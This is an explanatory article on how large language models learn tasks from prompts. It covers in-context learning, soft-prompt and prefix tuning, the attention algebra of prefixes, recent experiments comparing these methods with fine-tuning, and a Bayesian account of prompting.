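# In-context learning and prompt tuning in large language models: what they are, how they work, and whether they show general-purpose adaptation

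## What in-context learning and prompt tuning are

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which the numbers inside it usually stay fixed. In-context learning and prompt tuning are two ways of getting the model to take on a new task without changing those numbers. With in-context learning, a user improves the model's performance on a task by putting information about the task in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. This information is often a handful of worked examples, called demonstrations. In prompt tuning, a training procedure finds a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that don't correspond to real words but make the model perform the task when placed before its input. Both methods help show how far a trained model can adapt to something new.

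### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model that drew wide attention to in-context learning in 2020, a token averaged about 0.7 of a word. The model has a table that assigns each token in its vocabulary a vector, called the token's embedding, so a passage of a hundred tokens enters the network as a hundred vectors. The numbers in this table and all the other numbers set during training are the model's weights, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion.

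Language models are trained to predict the next token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so it is high when that probability was low and near zero when the probability was close to one. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way. The procedure doesn't explicitly train the model to pick up tasks from examples, which is partly why that ability surprised people.

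The model uses a transformer to get from the embeddings to a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design for machine translation, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, still describe it as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own vector, which starts as the embedding plus some information about word order. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Much of the computation treats each position separately. The components that carry information between positions are called attention heads.

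An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query is a search request, the key is the entry against which the head matches requests, and the value is the content that gets copied when the match is good. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, and the larger the product, the better the match. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is:

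Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by the square root of dₖ, the length of a key, because they suspected that long vectors make these products large and push the softmax into a range where training makes little progress. In a model that predicts from left to right, the head also blocks every later position, so no prediction can use text that comes after it. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, and GPT-3 had 96 heads in each of its 96 layers.

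The three matrices are weights, which stay fixed after training. The head uses them to compute queries, keys and values from the input text, so these change with every input. A frozen network can therefore process the same sentence quite differently depending on what came before it, and in-context learning relies on this.

### One task, taught three ways

Suppose somebody wants to sort restaurant reviews and has decided, for no good reason, to call the favourable ones "plim" and the unfavourable ones "dask". A prompt for the job could look like this:

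> The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. → dask
> Best noodles in town, and cheap too. → plim
> We waited an hour for stale bread. → dask
> Lovely terrace, and the fish was perfect. → plim
> The dessert alone was worth the trip. →

A capable model continues with "plim", although nothing in its training tied that word to good food. Attention makes this possible, since a head at the final arrow can retrieve the labels of the earlier reviews. One well-studied kind of head, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. That alone can't determine the label here, because two of the earlier arrows are followed by "plim" and two by "dask". Some part of the network also has to identify which reviews resemble the last one.

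A soft prompt replaces the four demonstrations with, say, twenty learned vectors of the same length as embeddings. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors on a set of labelled reviews while the model's weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the file of vectors can then put them in front of a review, without demonstrations, and get "plim" or "dask" back.

Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights by continuing to train it on labelled reviews. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that described GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. They also warned that a model fine-tuned on such narrow data can rely on accidental features of that data and do badly on other data.

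Prompt tuning combines features of in-context learning and fine-tuning. Its vectors take the place of a prompt, but the learning happens outside the model, through gradient descent, as in fine-tuning. A soft prompt that works is evidence that some input can get the frozen network to do the task. Only a prompt with demonstrations tests whether the network can work out a task for itself from a few examples.

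### What Brown and colleagues measured in 2020

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same general design, ranging from 125 million weights to 175 billion in the largest, GPT-3 itself. They tested all eight without changing any weights. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only an instruction in plain language. One-shot prompts added a single demonstration, and few-shot prompts included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100, because the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. For each test question, the researchers drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set. When a task had a fixed set of answers, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each. The model would get the review prompt above right if it gave "plim" a higher probability than "dask".

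On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size in all three settings, and the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest models on four tests.

| Test | 125 million, zero-shot | 125 million, few-shot | 175 billion, zero-shot | 175 billion, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 41.5 |
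| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 42.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 | 2.0 | 76.9 | 100 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 67.2 |

These scores are too old to judge current systems by. Prompts can now hold far more than 2,048 tokens, and developers use most of the later training to teach models to follow instructions. The experiment still matters because it defined what the debate is about, and because its results differ from one another in kind more than the averages suggest.

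On WebQuestions, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score by 27 points, past the 37.4 per cent of an 11-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the same data. The demonstrations answered other questions, so the facts needed for the test question had to be in the weights already. Brown and colleagues guessed that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model, and that the examples helped it adjust. Fill-in-the-blank examples seem to help in a similar way on LAMBADA, by showing that the missing text is exactly one word long, which a passage without instructions does not show. However, a single example gave a lower score than none (72.5 per cent against 76.2), and even the full set of examples lowered the smallest model's score.

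Removing symbols from a word, such as turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession", is a better candidate for learning in the ordinary sense. GPT-3 could seldom do it from an instruction alone, but got 45.4 per cent right after one demonstration and 67.2 per cent after a hundred. Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely that such strings were common in the training text, though they could not be certain. Demonstrations did not work for every simple rule, however. After a hundred of them, the same model restored only 0.44 per cent of words spelled backwards, a task a child would find just as easy. It also stayed at chance, 49.4 per cent, when judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

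### A narrow definition and a broad one

Most research since then has defined in-context learning narrowly, as learning a mapping from inputs to outputs from a few example pairs. The review prompt fits this definition exactly. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) call this the few-shot supervised case and regard it as a small part of a much broader range of in-context learning.

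Their own definition compares the prediction errors of two predictors, each the best possible given what it has access to. The first has everything earlier in a sequence, while the second has only the current item and its position. If the first does better on average, the context carries usable information, and they propose that training on such sequences will produce some kind of in-context learning. (The second predictor gets the position so that sequences which are always identical do not count.) Under this definition, a model learns in context when it follows an instruction, continues a time series or plays a role assigned in the prompt. It also does so when it chooses the plural verb "feed" in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", because that choice depends on "Boys", several words earlier.

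Lampinen and colleagues raise the objection that a definition this wide covers nearly everything a language model does. They reply that most people would agree a model has learned something if it receives a new definition and then uses it correctly to answer questions. Keeping track of which new character in a story owns the snake differs from that only by degree, so it is hard to say which cases should no longer count as learning. This is a reasonably good argument that the cases are continuous. But if in-context learning is present almost wherever context helps, its presence alone doesn't show that a model is flexible. Even a model that counts which words tend to follow which has a little of it. The important question is how far the ability generalises, so Lampinen and colleagues ask how new the learned material can be, in how many formats it can arrive, and how freely the model can apply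 it afterwards.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or only recognized tasks it had seen in training. They described a range of possibilities, from seeing the same task again in a different format to learning a skill from scratch, and expected the answer to vary by task. They thought translation had to be learned in training, but that unscrambling words was more likely to be learned from the prompt.

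Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the two ends of that range into definitions. Task recognition means using the prompt to identify a task the model already knew. It needs the example inputs and the set of labels, but it makes no use of which label goes with which input. If a model relies on recognition alone, then for a test input x and demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ),

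p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

Task learning means learning a rule from the prompt that the model did not already have, so it depends on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" are so common in training text that a model can easily recognise the task, and it may still answer correctly when the demonstrations have the wrong labels.

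The model can't do this when the labels are invented words. If somebody shuffled "plim" and "dask" at random among the reviews, the model couldn't work out from the prompt which word means praise. Pan and colleagues likewise used numbers, letters or symbols as labels, and they assigned them afresh for every prompt because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative". By their definition, the review prompt therefore requires task learning.

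This involves very little learning, though. The model can already tell praise from complaint, so it only has to learn from the demonstrations which of two words goes with each. Pan and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a model may be mapping the new labels back onto concepts from its training, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. A harder test would assign the labels by a rule that matches no familiar concept, such as "plim" for every review whose third word has an even number of letters.

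Even so, the distinction seems to reflect a real difference within the models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed both abilities through training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with weaker in-context learning overall. Researchers still disagree about how a network carries out either one. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), lists in-context learning among several phenomena of large models that are difficult to explain with a single theory.

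### Four counts on which to judge adaptation

Calling a system a general-purpose adapter involves several claims, and people often use evidence for one as evidence for the rest. It is safer to assess four things separately: how wide a range of tasks the system can take on, how novel those tasks are, how much experience it needs, and whether it keeps what it gains.

A model can perform many tasks without being able to learn new ones. If it had learned ten thousand tasks in training and used its prompt only to identify which one was needed, it would look versatile on a large set of benchmarks but fail at any task it hadn't learned. A model can also handle new content while performing only one task. Lampinen and colleagues describe a simple memory exercise in which a network receives a pattern and has to reproduce it after a delay. A network trained on this can store and return patterns it has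 never seen before, but it can't do anything else.

The amount of experience needed is the easiest criterion to misread. Four reviews suffice for "plim" and "dask" because the model had already learned nearly everything the task required during training, so a low number of demonstrations may mean that the task was hardly new. A model might need hundreds of examples to learn a strange rule, and if it succeeded, it would do well on novelty but poorly on the amount of experience needed. The amount also depends on whether training is included. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3, though quick at test time, had seen much more text in training than a person sees in a lifetime. Whether that should count against it depends on the comparison, since people also come to a new task with years of experience.

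In-context learning's greatest weakness is that what the model learns does not last. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare current language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Information in the prompt does not change the weights that hold long-term knowledge, so the model loses a skill it learned there once the text is removed. Lampinen and colleagues think the boundary between learning within a context and learning across contexts is partly an artefact of how engineers currently build models, and methods that update weights during use have begun to blur it. But a model with fixed weights must work out "plim" and "dask" again each time a user pastes in the four reviews. A soft prompt lasts as long as its file is kept, but it covers only the task it was trained for.

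## How prompt tuning works and what it achieves

Training a soft prompt works much like training the model itself, except that gradient descent changes only the numbers in the prompt. Suppose an engineer has a few thousand restaurant reviews labelled "plim" or "dask". The engineer creates m vectors and fills them with random numbers or copies them from the embeddings of real words, often the labels themselves. Software puts these vectors in front of an embedded review, runs the whole sequence through the model and reads off the probability of the correct label. For a soft prompt P and labelled examples (x, y), training looks for the P that minimises the usual loss,

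L(P) = −Σ log p(y | [P; x])

where [P; x] means the prompt's vectors followed by the embedded input.

Next, gradient descent works backwards from the loss to the prompt. The prompt enters at the bottom of the network, so this pass has to go through every layer, and each training step takes a lot of computation. But only the vectors in P change at the end of the step. The loop then repeats with a new batch of reviews.

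Prompt tuning saves storage. A prompt of 100 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 409,600 trained numbers, while an 11-billion-weight model has about 27,000 times as many weights. At four bytes per number, the prompt takes up 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 45 gigabytes for a fine-tuned copy of the model. A company can run one copy of the model and put a different prompt in front of each customer's input.

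### The first experiments

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning both date from 2021, and the models in the original papers are now only of historical interest. The papers are still useful because they varied model size and prompt length while holding other things fixed.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) learned a prefix of extra keys and values for every layer of the network. They had GPT-2 describe restaurants in a sentence or two from tables of facts. With 250,000 learned numbers, under 0.1 per cent of the model's 345 million weights, prefix tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with descriptions written by people. Fine-tuning the whole model scored 68.2. Prefix tuning scored lower than fine-tuning when another model, BART, summarised news articles. A prefix with 2 per cent as many numbers as the model scored 36.05 on a similar measure, against 37.25 for fine-tuning, and a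 prefix with 0.1 per cent scored 35.05. The best prefix length was about 10 positions for the tables and 200 for the news.

When Li and Liang trained vectors at the input only, the best BLEU score on the restaurant tables fell to 62.2, and they concluded that input vectors alone weren't expressive enough. Later that year, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that this weakness depended heavily on model size. They used five sizes of Google's T5 model and trained a separate soft prompt for each of the eight language-understanding tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Prompt tuning did clearly worse than fine-tuning with the small models but matched it at 11 billion weights.

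Prompt length mattered less in large models too. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with just one. Going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains. A single vector of 4,096 numbers seems too small to hold instructions for a task the model knew nothing about, so this is an early hint that the prompt mostly selects among things a large model can already do.

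Prompt tuning also beat GPT-3's few-shot scores by a wide margin, even with a T5 model less than 1/220th of GPT-3's size. The comparison favours prompt tuning, because each prompt trained for up to 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, or 960,000 examples counting repeats, while GPT-3 had only the demonstrations that fitted in its prompt. Still, soft prompts got the largest T5 to 76.2 per cent on a test where GPT-3 had stayed at chance, which was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. T5 is a different model, so this result can't prove that GPT-3 had the ability, but it does show that failing with demonstrations is weak evidence that a frozen model can't do a task.

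Soft prompts could not easily override some of the tendencies T5 learned in pretraining. T5 was pretrained to fill in gaps in text, and every answer began with a special marker that doesn't appear in ordinary text. Fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but with prompt tuning, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label on many of the tasks and scored zero. Lester and colleagues fixed this by first training T5 to continue ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as its original training. The largest model performed fairly well even without this extra training.

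Leaving the model's weights unchanged sometimes improves results on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on questions from school textbooks. Prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3. On five other question sets, the two methods scored within two points of each other, and fine-tuning scored higher on two of them. Li and Liang saw a similar benefit when GPT-2 described facts on topics missing from its training examples. Prefix tuning beat fine-tuning by 18 BLEU points in the 345-million-weight model but by under 5 in a larger one. A likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts enough weights to fit accidental features of the training set, although Li and Liang left the cause open.

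### What a prefix does to an attention head

The effect of a prefix on a single attention head is simple enough to work out exactly. Take the query q at some position in the text. Without a prefix, the head scores each real token j, which has key kⱼ and value vⱼ, as sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√dₖ, and outputs

o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A prefix adds some learned keys with scores tₚ and learned values uₚ. Let Z′ = Σₚ exp(tₚ). The softmax now divides everything by Z + Z′, so the new output is

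(Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ + Σₚ exp(tₚ) uₚ) / (Z + Z′) = (1 − a) o + a u

Here a = Z′/(Z + Z′) is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and u is the weighted average of the prefix values. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) gives the same formula. The prefix shrinks the head's original output a little and adds a learned term to it.

The prefix reduces the attention on every real token by the same proportion. Suppose that at the end of "The dessert alone was worth the trip", the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "worth" and 0.2 on "dessert". If the prefix takes half of the total, these fall to 0.3 and 0.1, which is still three to one. The ratio of the attention weights on any two real tokens j and l is exp(sⱼ − sₗ), which contains no term from the prefix.

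The size of *a* depends on the number of prefix entries relative to the number of input tokens. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a long prefix crowds out the input and a short one has little influence on a long input. This may partly explain why Li and Liang needed 200 positions for news articles averaging 431 words and only 10 for their much shorter tables.

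The same algebra covers ordinary prompts. In a model that reads from left to right, a soft prompt or a set of demonstrations placed at the start produces keys and values at every layer, and these do not depend on the input that follows. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) therefore treat demonstrations as an unoptimised prefix, and prompt tuning as a prefix restricted to keys and values that the frozen network can produce from some input vectors. Prefix tuning has the most freedom of the three because it sets the keys and values directly.

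### Whether prompts can add new skills

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, drew a general conclusion from this algebra. Prompts, demonstrations, soft prompts and prefixes can't change how a head divides its attention among the tokens of the input. They can only add a bias to the head's output, so they are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. Petrov and colleagues concluded that these methods can elicit skills a model acquired in pretraining but may be unable to teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach limits of their own by a Bayesian argument.)

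Suppose a task's label depends on the third word of the review, and no head in the model picks out third words. A prefix couldn't make a head in the first layer favour that word over its neighbours, but fine-tuning could, by changing the matrices that produce the queries and keys. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related result for single-layer transformers. It constructs small datasets that such a network can't reproduce with any soft prompt, however long. The difficulty arises when two examples share a token but need different outputs for it.

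This argument is weaker for real language models, which have dozens of layers. The ratio of attention between two real tokens stays fixed only if their keys and the current query stay fixed, as they do in the first layer. But the prefix affects the first layer's output, which goes into the residual stream, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from that. A prefix can therefore indirectly change relative attention from the second layer upwards. In experiments on large language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that prefixes did alter attention patterns significantly, and more so as the prefix got longer. The same models performed badly, so changing attention patterns isn't necessarily useful.

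*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) later made the case for the other side. A universal approximator can come as close as one likes to any function in a very broad class. A transformer with suitable weights may have this property even if a given language model does not. Together, the theoretical results rule out very little for a deep network, so we have to look at trained models to see what prompt tuning can achieve.

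*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports prefix tuning on a GPT-2 with random weights, and so no skills from pretraining. The tuned model did barely better than always choosing the most common class, and seems to have learned little more than which class that was. The same procedure worked well with pretrained weights. So the prefix can't do much by itself, at least in a model of that kind, and pretraining supplies nearly all of the skill.

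### Evidence from newer models

*ReasonCACHE* is the most serious challenge to Petrov and colleagues, because developers normally teach reasoning by changing weights. Gupta and colleagues froze Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, and trained a prefix for every layer on written-out solutions to problems in mathematics, science and logic. The model then answered 41.92 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Full fine-tuning on the same data scored about 11 per cent lower and produced longer answers. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices, gave the shortest answers but was also less accurate than the prefix. Ordinary prompt tuning brought only modest gains.

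A second experiment tested the older model LLaMA-2 on school mathematics. The prefix needed 59 per cent less data than LoRA to reach 50 per cent accuracy. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the prefix left the model's accuracy at about 13 per cent, while the methods that changed weights lowered it to about 10 per cent. Gupta and colleagues put this down to their training data, from which they had removed all solutions longer than 4,096 tokens.

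They attribute the prefix's success to the new directions it adds to the values that a head mixes together. In the pretrained LLaMA-2, the values in most heads of the last layer used less than half of the available dimensions. A head can only output mixtures of the values it receives, so text alone leaves many directions unused. The learned prefix values lay mostly (typically 70 to 90 per cent, by their measure) outside the directions the model normally used. LoRA reaches these directions less easily because its correction acts on the input. For a text whose vectors span t independent directions, a correction of rank r can add at most min(t, r) new ones, whereas a prefix with m entries can add up to m.

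In a small example from the paper, all the token vectors lie on one line, with one kind of token on the positive side of zero and the other on the negative side. The head has to output a different new direction for each kind. LoRA fails because everything it can produce from these tokens also lies on a single line. A prefix with two entries succeeds because one key matches the positive queries, the other matches the negative ones, and each has the required output as its value.

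This example is a good illustration of what prefixes are able to do, and it fits the view of Petrov and colleagues better than it might seem to. The frozen queries already separated the two kinds of token. All the prefix did was attach a new output to a distinction the network could already draw, and "plim" and "dask" require exactly the same thing. The theorem in *ReasonCACHE* also compares prefixes with LoRA, while Petrov and colleagues compared them with full fine-tuning. Beating full fine-tuning on one benchmark is a fact about what training finds with a limited amount of data. It doesn't mean that the prefix could represent something that changed weights could not. (The benchmark is also small: with 198 questions, chance alone gives a score of 42 per cent a standard error of about 3.5 points.)

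Qwen-2.5 could already reason before the experiment. It had seen a great deal of scientific and mathematical text and had been through instruction training. The model was weak on AIME to begin with, and its result there is consistent with the prefix mainly bringing out existing ability, although the missing long solutions could also explain it.

Evidence from repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) put short texts describing different reasoning strategies before mathematics problems and counted how many problems a small model solved at least once in K attempts. The texts helped clearly when K was small or moderate, and less as K grew. If a model finds most of the same answers anyway with enough attempts, the texts have mainly made those answers more frequent. They then turned such texts into soft prompts and trained them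 by reinforcement learning, with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping the prompts' effects distinct. This improved the share of problems solved within four attempts by up to 11.6 per cent over standard methods. They describe the soft prompts as changing which approaches the frozen model tends to try.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of four to eight billion weights on 12 behaviours. They had each fine-tuned model read a prompt, then gave the keys and values it computed to the original model, which wrote the answer. Conventions such as always replying in German mostly carried over, but capabilities such as extracting records into a structured format, or turning Georgian and Hungarian spelling into sounds, mostly did not. For those, the fine-tuned weights were also needed while writing the answer. This supports the idea that keys and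 values are better at steering a model than at giving it new skills. It isn't conclusive, because these keys and values weren't optimised for use in the original model, and a prefix trained for that purpose might have done better.

### Starting from demonstrations

Most of the results so far relied on thousands of training examples. When there are only a few, a soft prompt that starts from random words can do worse than putting the examples in the prompt. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, combined the two methods. They ran the model on the demonstrations and used the keys and values it computed at each layer as the starting point for a prefix. Gradient descent then adjusted the prefix so that the model gave the right output for each demonstration. Because the model could copy a demonstration's answer from the prefix, in most of the tests they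 hid the part that came from that demonstration. They also dropped random parts of the prefix during training to reduce overfitting.

The comparison used MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (23 kinds of difficult puzzle) and ARC (puzzles that require inferring how one coloured grid turns into another). The models were small, with three billion weights for MMLU, eight billion for BIG-Bench Hard and one billion for ARC, so the percentages below are meaningful only relative to each other.

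| Method | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Prompt tuning, 32 vectors | 39.2 | 50.8 | 12.0 |
| Prefix tuning, 32 positions | 39.9 | 52.7 | 9.3 |
| Context Tuning (prefix version) | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| Test-time training | 43.6 | 57.8 | 23.8 |

Test-time training briefly changes the model's weights for each task, and Context Tuning matched its performance in half the time or less. Context Tuning outperformed demonstrations in newer models too. On BIG-Bench Hard, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 63.1 to 69.1 per cent, while a prefix that didn't start from the demonstrations lowered the score to 56.4.

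Further training on the same few demonstrations improved the results, so a single pass through them evidently leaves some of their information unused. The model's prior ability still mattered a great deal. The one-billion-weight model couldn't solve any of the 400 ARC test puzzles until Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned its weights on 400 other ARC puzzles. After that, it solved 13.3 per cent with demonstrations and 23.8 per cent with the trained prefix. Much of the improvement on ARC also came from the size of the prefix, since one that was as long as the demonstrations but started from random words reached 20.5 per cent.

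### Soft prompts as stored memories

A soft prompt is small enough that a system could make a new one after every problem. Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) built such a system in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*. Their work is relevant to persistence, the criterion on which in-context learning does worst. After each mathematics problem, the system creates a soft prompt of 20 vectors from the question's embeddings and trains it for ten steps by reinforcement learning. There is no answer key, so the model attempts the problem eight times, and the attempts that agree with the most common answer earn a reward. The system stores each soft prompt, and for a new problem it retrieves the one trained on the most similar earlier problem. The model then answers both with and without that prompt. If the two answers differ, a separate model trained to grade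 mathematical reasoning picks one.

On 500 competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 45 to 51.4 per cent with stored prompts, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 67 to 72.6. On a smaller set called AMC23, Llama improved from 20 to 26 per cent and Qwen from 50 to 62.5. But much of the improvement may come from the grading model. In a control experiment, Dorovatas and colleagues had the base model answer twice without stored prompts, and the same grader chose between the answers. Llama scored 25 per cent on AMC23, only a point less than with stored prompts, and Qwen scored 57. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Qwen did better without stored prompts (16 per cent) than with them (12 or 13, depending on how the system retrieved them). They report no such control for the set of 500 problems, where the system had the most time to accumulate prompts.

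Even a prompt trained on just one problem raised Qwen's score on the whole of AMC23 from 50 to 65 per cent. That figure is too high, since Dorovatas and colleagues picked the best such prompt by its score on the same problems. Still, ten training steps on a single question, guided only by the model's own majority vote, can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. The prompt far more likely led the model to work in a better way.

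To refute Petrov and colleagues, an experiment would have to show a frozen model learning, through a prefix, a task that needs attention patterns it demonstrably lacked. None of these experiments was designed to test this. They do show that "eliciting" covers more than the word suggests. In a capable model with many layers, training a prefix on a few examples can work better than having the model read them once, and can match or beat some methods that change weights. If a prefix gets a network to combine its existing operations in a new way, it is hard to say whether the prefix elicited a skill or taught one. In practice, a learned prompt is likely to work only when the model already has the operations that a task requires.

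### Why soft prompts are hard to read and to move

Being able to read what a soft prompt contains would help settle the question. Lester and colleagues tried this by looking up the words whose embeddings lay closest to each learned vector. These neighbours formed sensible groups, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". The task's labels often appeared too, especially when the vectors had started out as those labels. For a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, many neighbours were words like "science" and "technology", so the prompt may have prepared the model for that subject. However, the words made no sense as an instruction when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same neighbours.

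This is expected, because training uses gradient descent to lower the loss, and nothing in that process keeps the vectors near real words. A vector's effect may come from how it differs from its nearest word. Prefixes are even harder to interpret, because their keys and values sit inside the network, where there is no vocabulary to compare them with, and in *ReasonCACHE* they lay mostly in directions the model hardly used.

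Soft prompts also don't carry over readily from one model to another. If two models have embeddings of different lengths, the vectors won't fit. Even if the lengths match, the 300th number in a vector has no fixed meaning across models, because each model develops its own embeddings and weights in training. A prefix must also match the number of layers and the size of the keys. The four reviews labelled "plim" and "dask" are ordinary text that a user can paste into any language model, but a soft prompt trained on them will usually have to be trained again when the developer replaces the model.

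## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Experiments with prompt tuning suggest that a prompt mostly draws on operations the model already has. Some theoretical work based on the training objective supports much the same conclusion. It treats a well-trained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which task is at hand. The predictor weighs each task to which it gives some prior probability by how well that task fits the text so far.

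### From prediction error to a mixture of tasks

Genewein and colleagues derive this from a simple training loop. Each round draws a task τ at random from some distribution P(τ). A task is any rule that produces sequences with certain probabilities, such as a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. The task generates a sequence x of N tokens, which the network receives without a label identifying the task. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower its loss on that sequence.

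Someone who knew P(τ) but not which task came up would give the sequence the probability

ξ(x) = Σ_τ P(τ) P(x | τ)

with an integral in place of the sum if the tasks form a continuous range. Now let π(x) be the probability that the network gives to the same sequence. Averaged over training sequences, the network's loss exceeds the loss of ξ by

E[−log π(x)] − E[−log ξ(x)] = E[log(ξ(x) / π(x))] = KL(ξ‖π)

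This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if π and ξ agree on every sequence. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the network towards ξ. Dividing the probability of the first n tokens by that of the first n − 1 shows how ξ predicts a single token:

ξ(xₙ | x₍<ₙ₎) = Σ_τ P(τ | x₍<ₙ₎) P(xₙ | x₍<ₙ₎, τ), where P(τ | x₍<ₙ₎) ∝ P(τ) P(x₍<ₙ₎ | τ)

The ideal prediction is therefore an average of one predictor per task, weighted by each task's posterior probability. That probability depends on how common the task was in training and how well it fits the text so far. If a task repeatedly assigns low probability to the tokens that appear, its predictor soon contributes almost nothing to the average. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, so this looks like an explanation of in-context learning. The result assumes that the network can represent ξ and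 that training reaches the minimum.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose every training sequence comes from a different coin, and all probabilities of heads θ between 0 and 1 are equally common. After n tosses with h heads, the posterior is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Its mean is the probability that the next toss is heads, and the integrals work out to

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. Three tails lower it to 1/5, and a head after that raises it to 2/6, or 1/3. After 98 tosses with 19 heads, the prediction is also 1/5 (20/100), but one more head raises it only to 21/101, about 0.208.

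The two prefixes lead to the same next prediction, but the predictor behaves very differently afterwards. After three tails the posterior still covers a wide range of biases, while after 98 tosses it is concentrated near 0.2. To prompt this predictor for a coin with bias 0.2, one needs the concentrated posterior, so that the prediction starts at 0.2 and stays there.

### When some prompt is optimal

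Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if it makes the pretrained predictor as good on the target as a predictor built for the target alone. This is possible when the target is a single task that had some probability in training, because a long enough prompt can then concentrate the posterior on that task. For coins with uniformly distributed biases, the posterior variance after n tosses is at most about 1/(4n), so the standard deviation after a hundred tosses is no more than 0.05.

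A substantially novel task is one of two cases where this fails. Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability by its fit to the text, so if the prior is zero, no text can raise the result. For the coin predictor, a sequence with heads on every prime-numbered toss and tails otherwise would be novel. The predictor would treat it as a coin that seldom lands heads, and no prefix of tosses would get it to predict heads on just the prime-numbered ones. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training doesn't count as novel, because coins with nearly the same bias lead to nearly the same predictions. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that for the largest models it's hard to say what counts as substantially novel, since nobody knows which tasks the models' training text contained.

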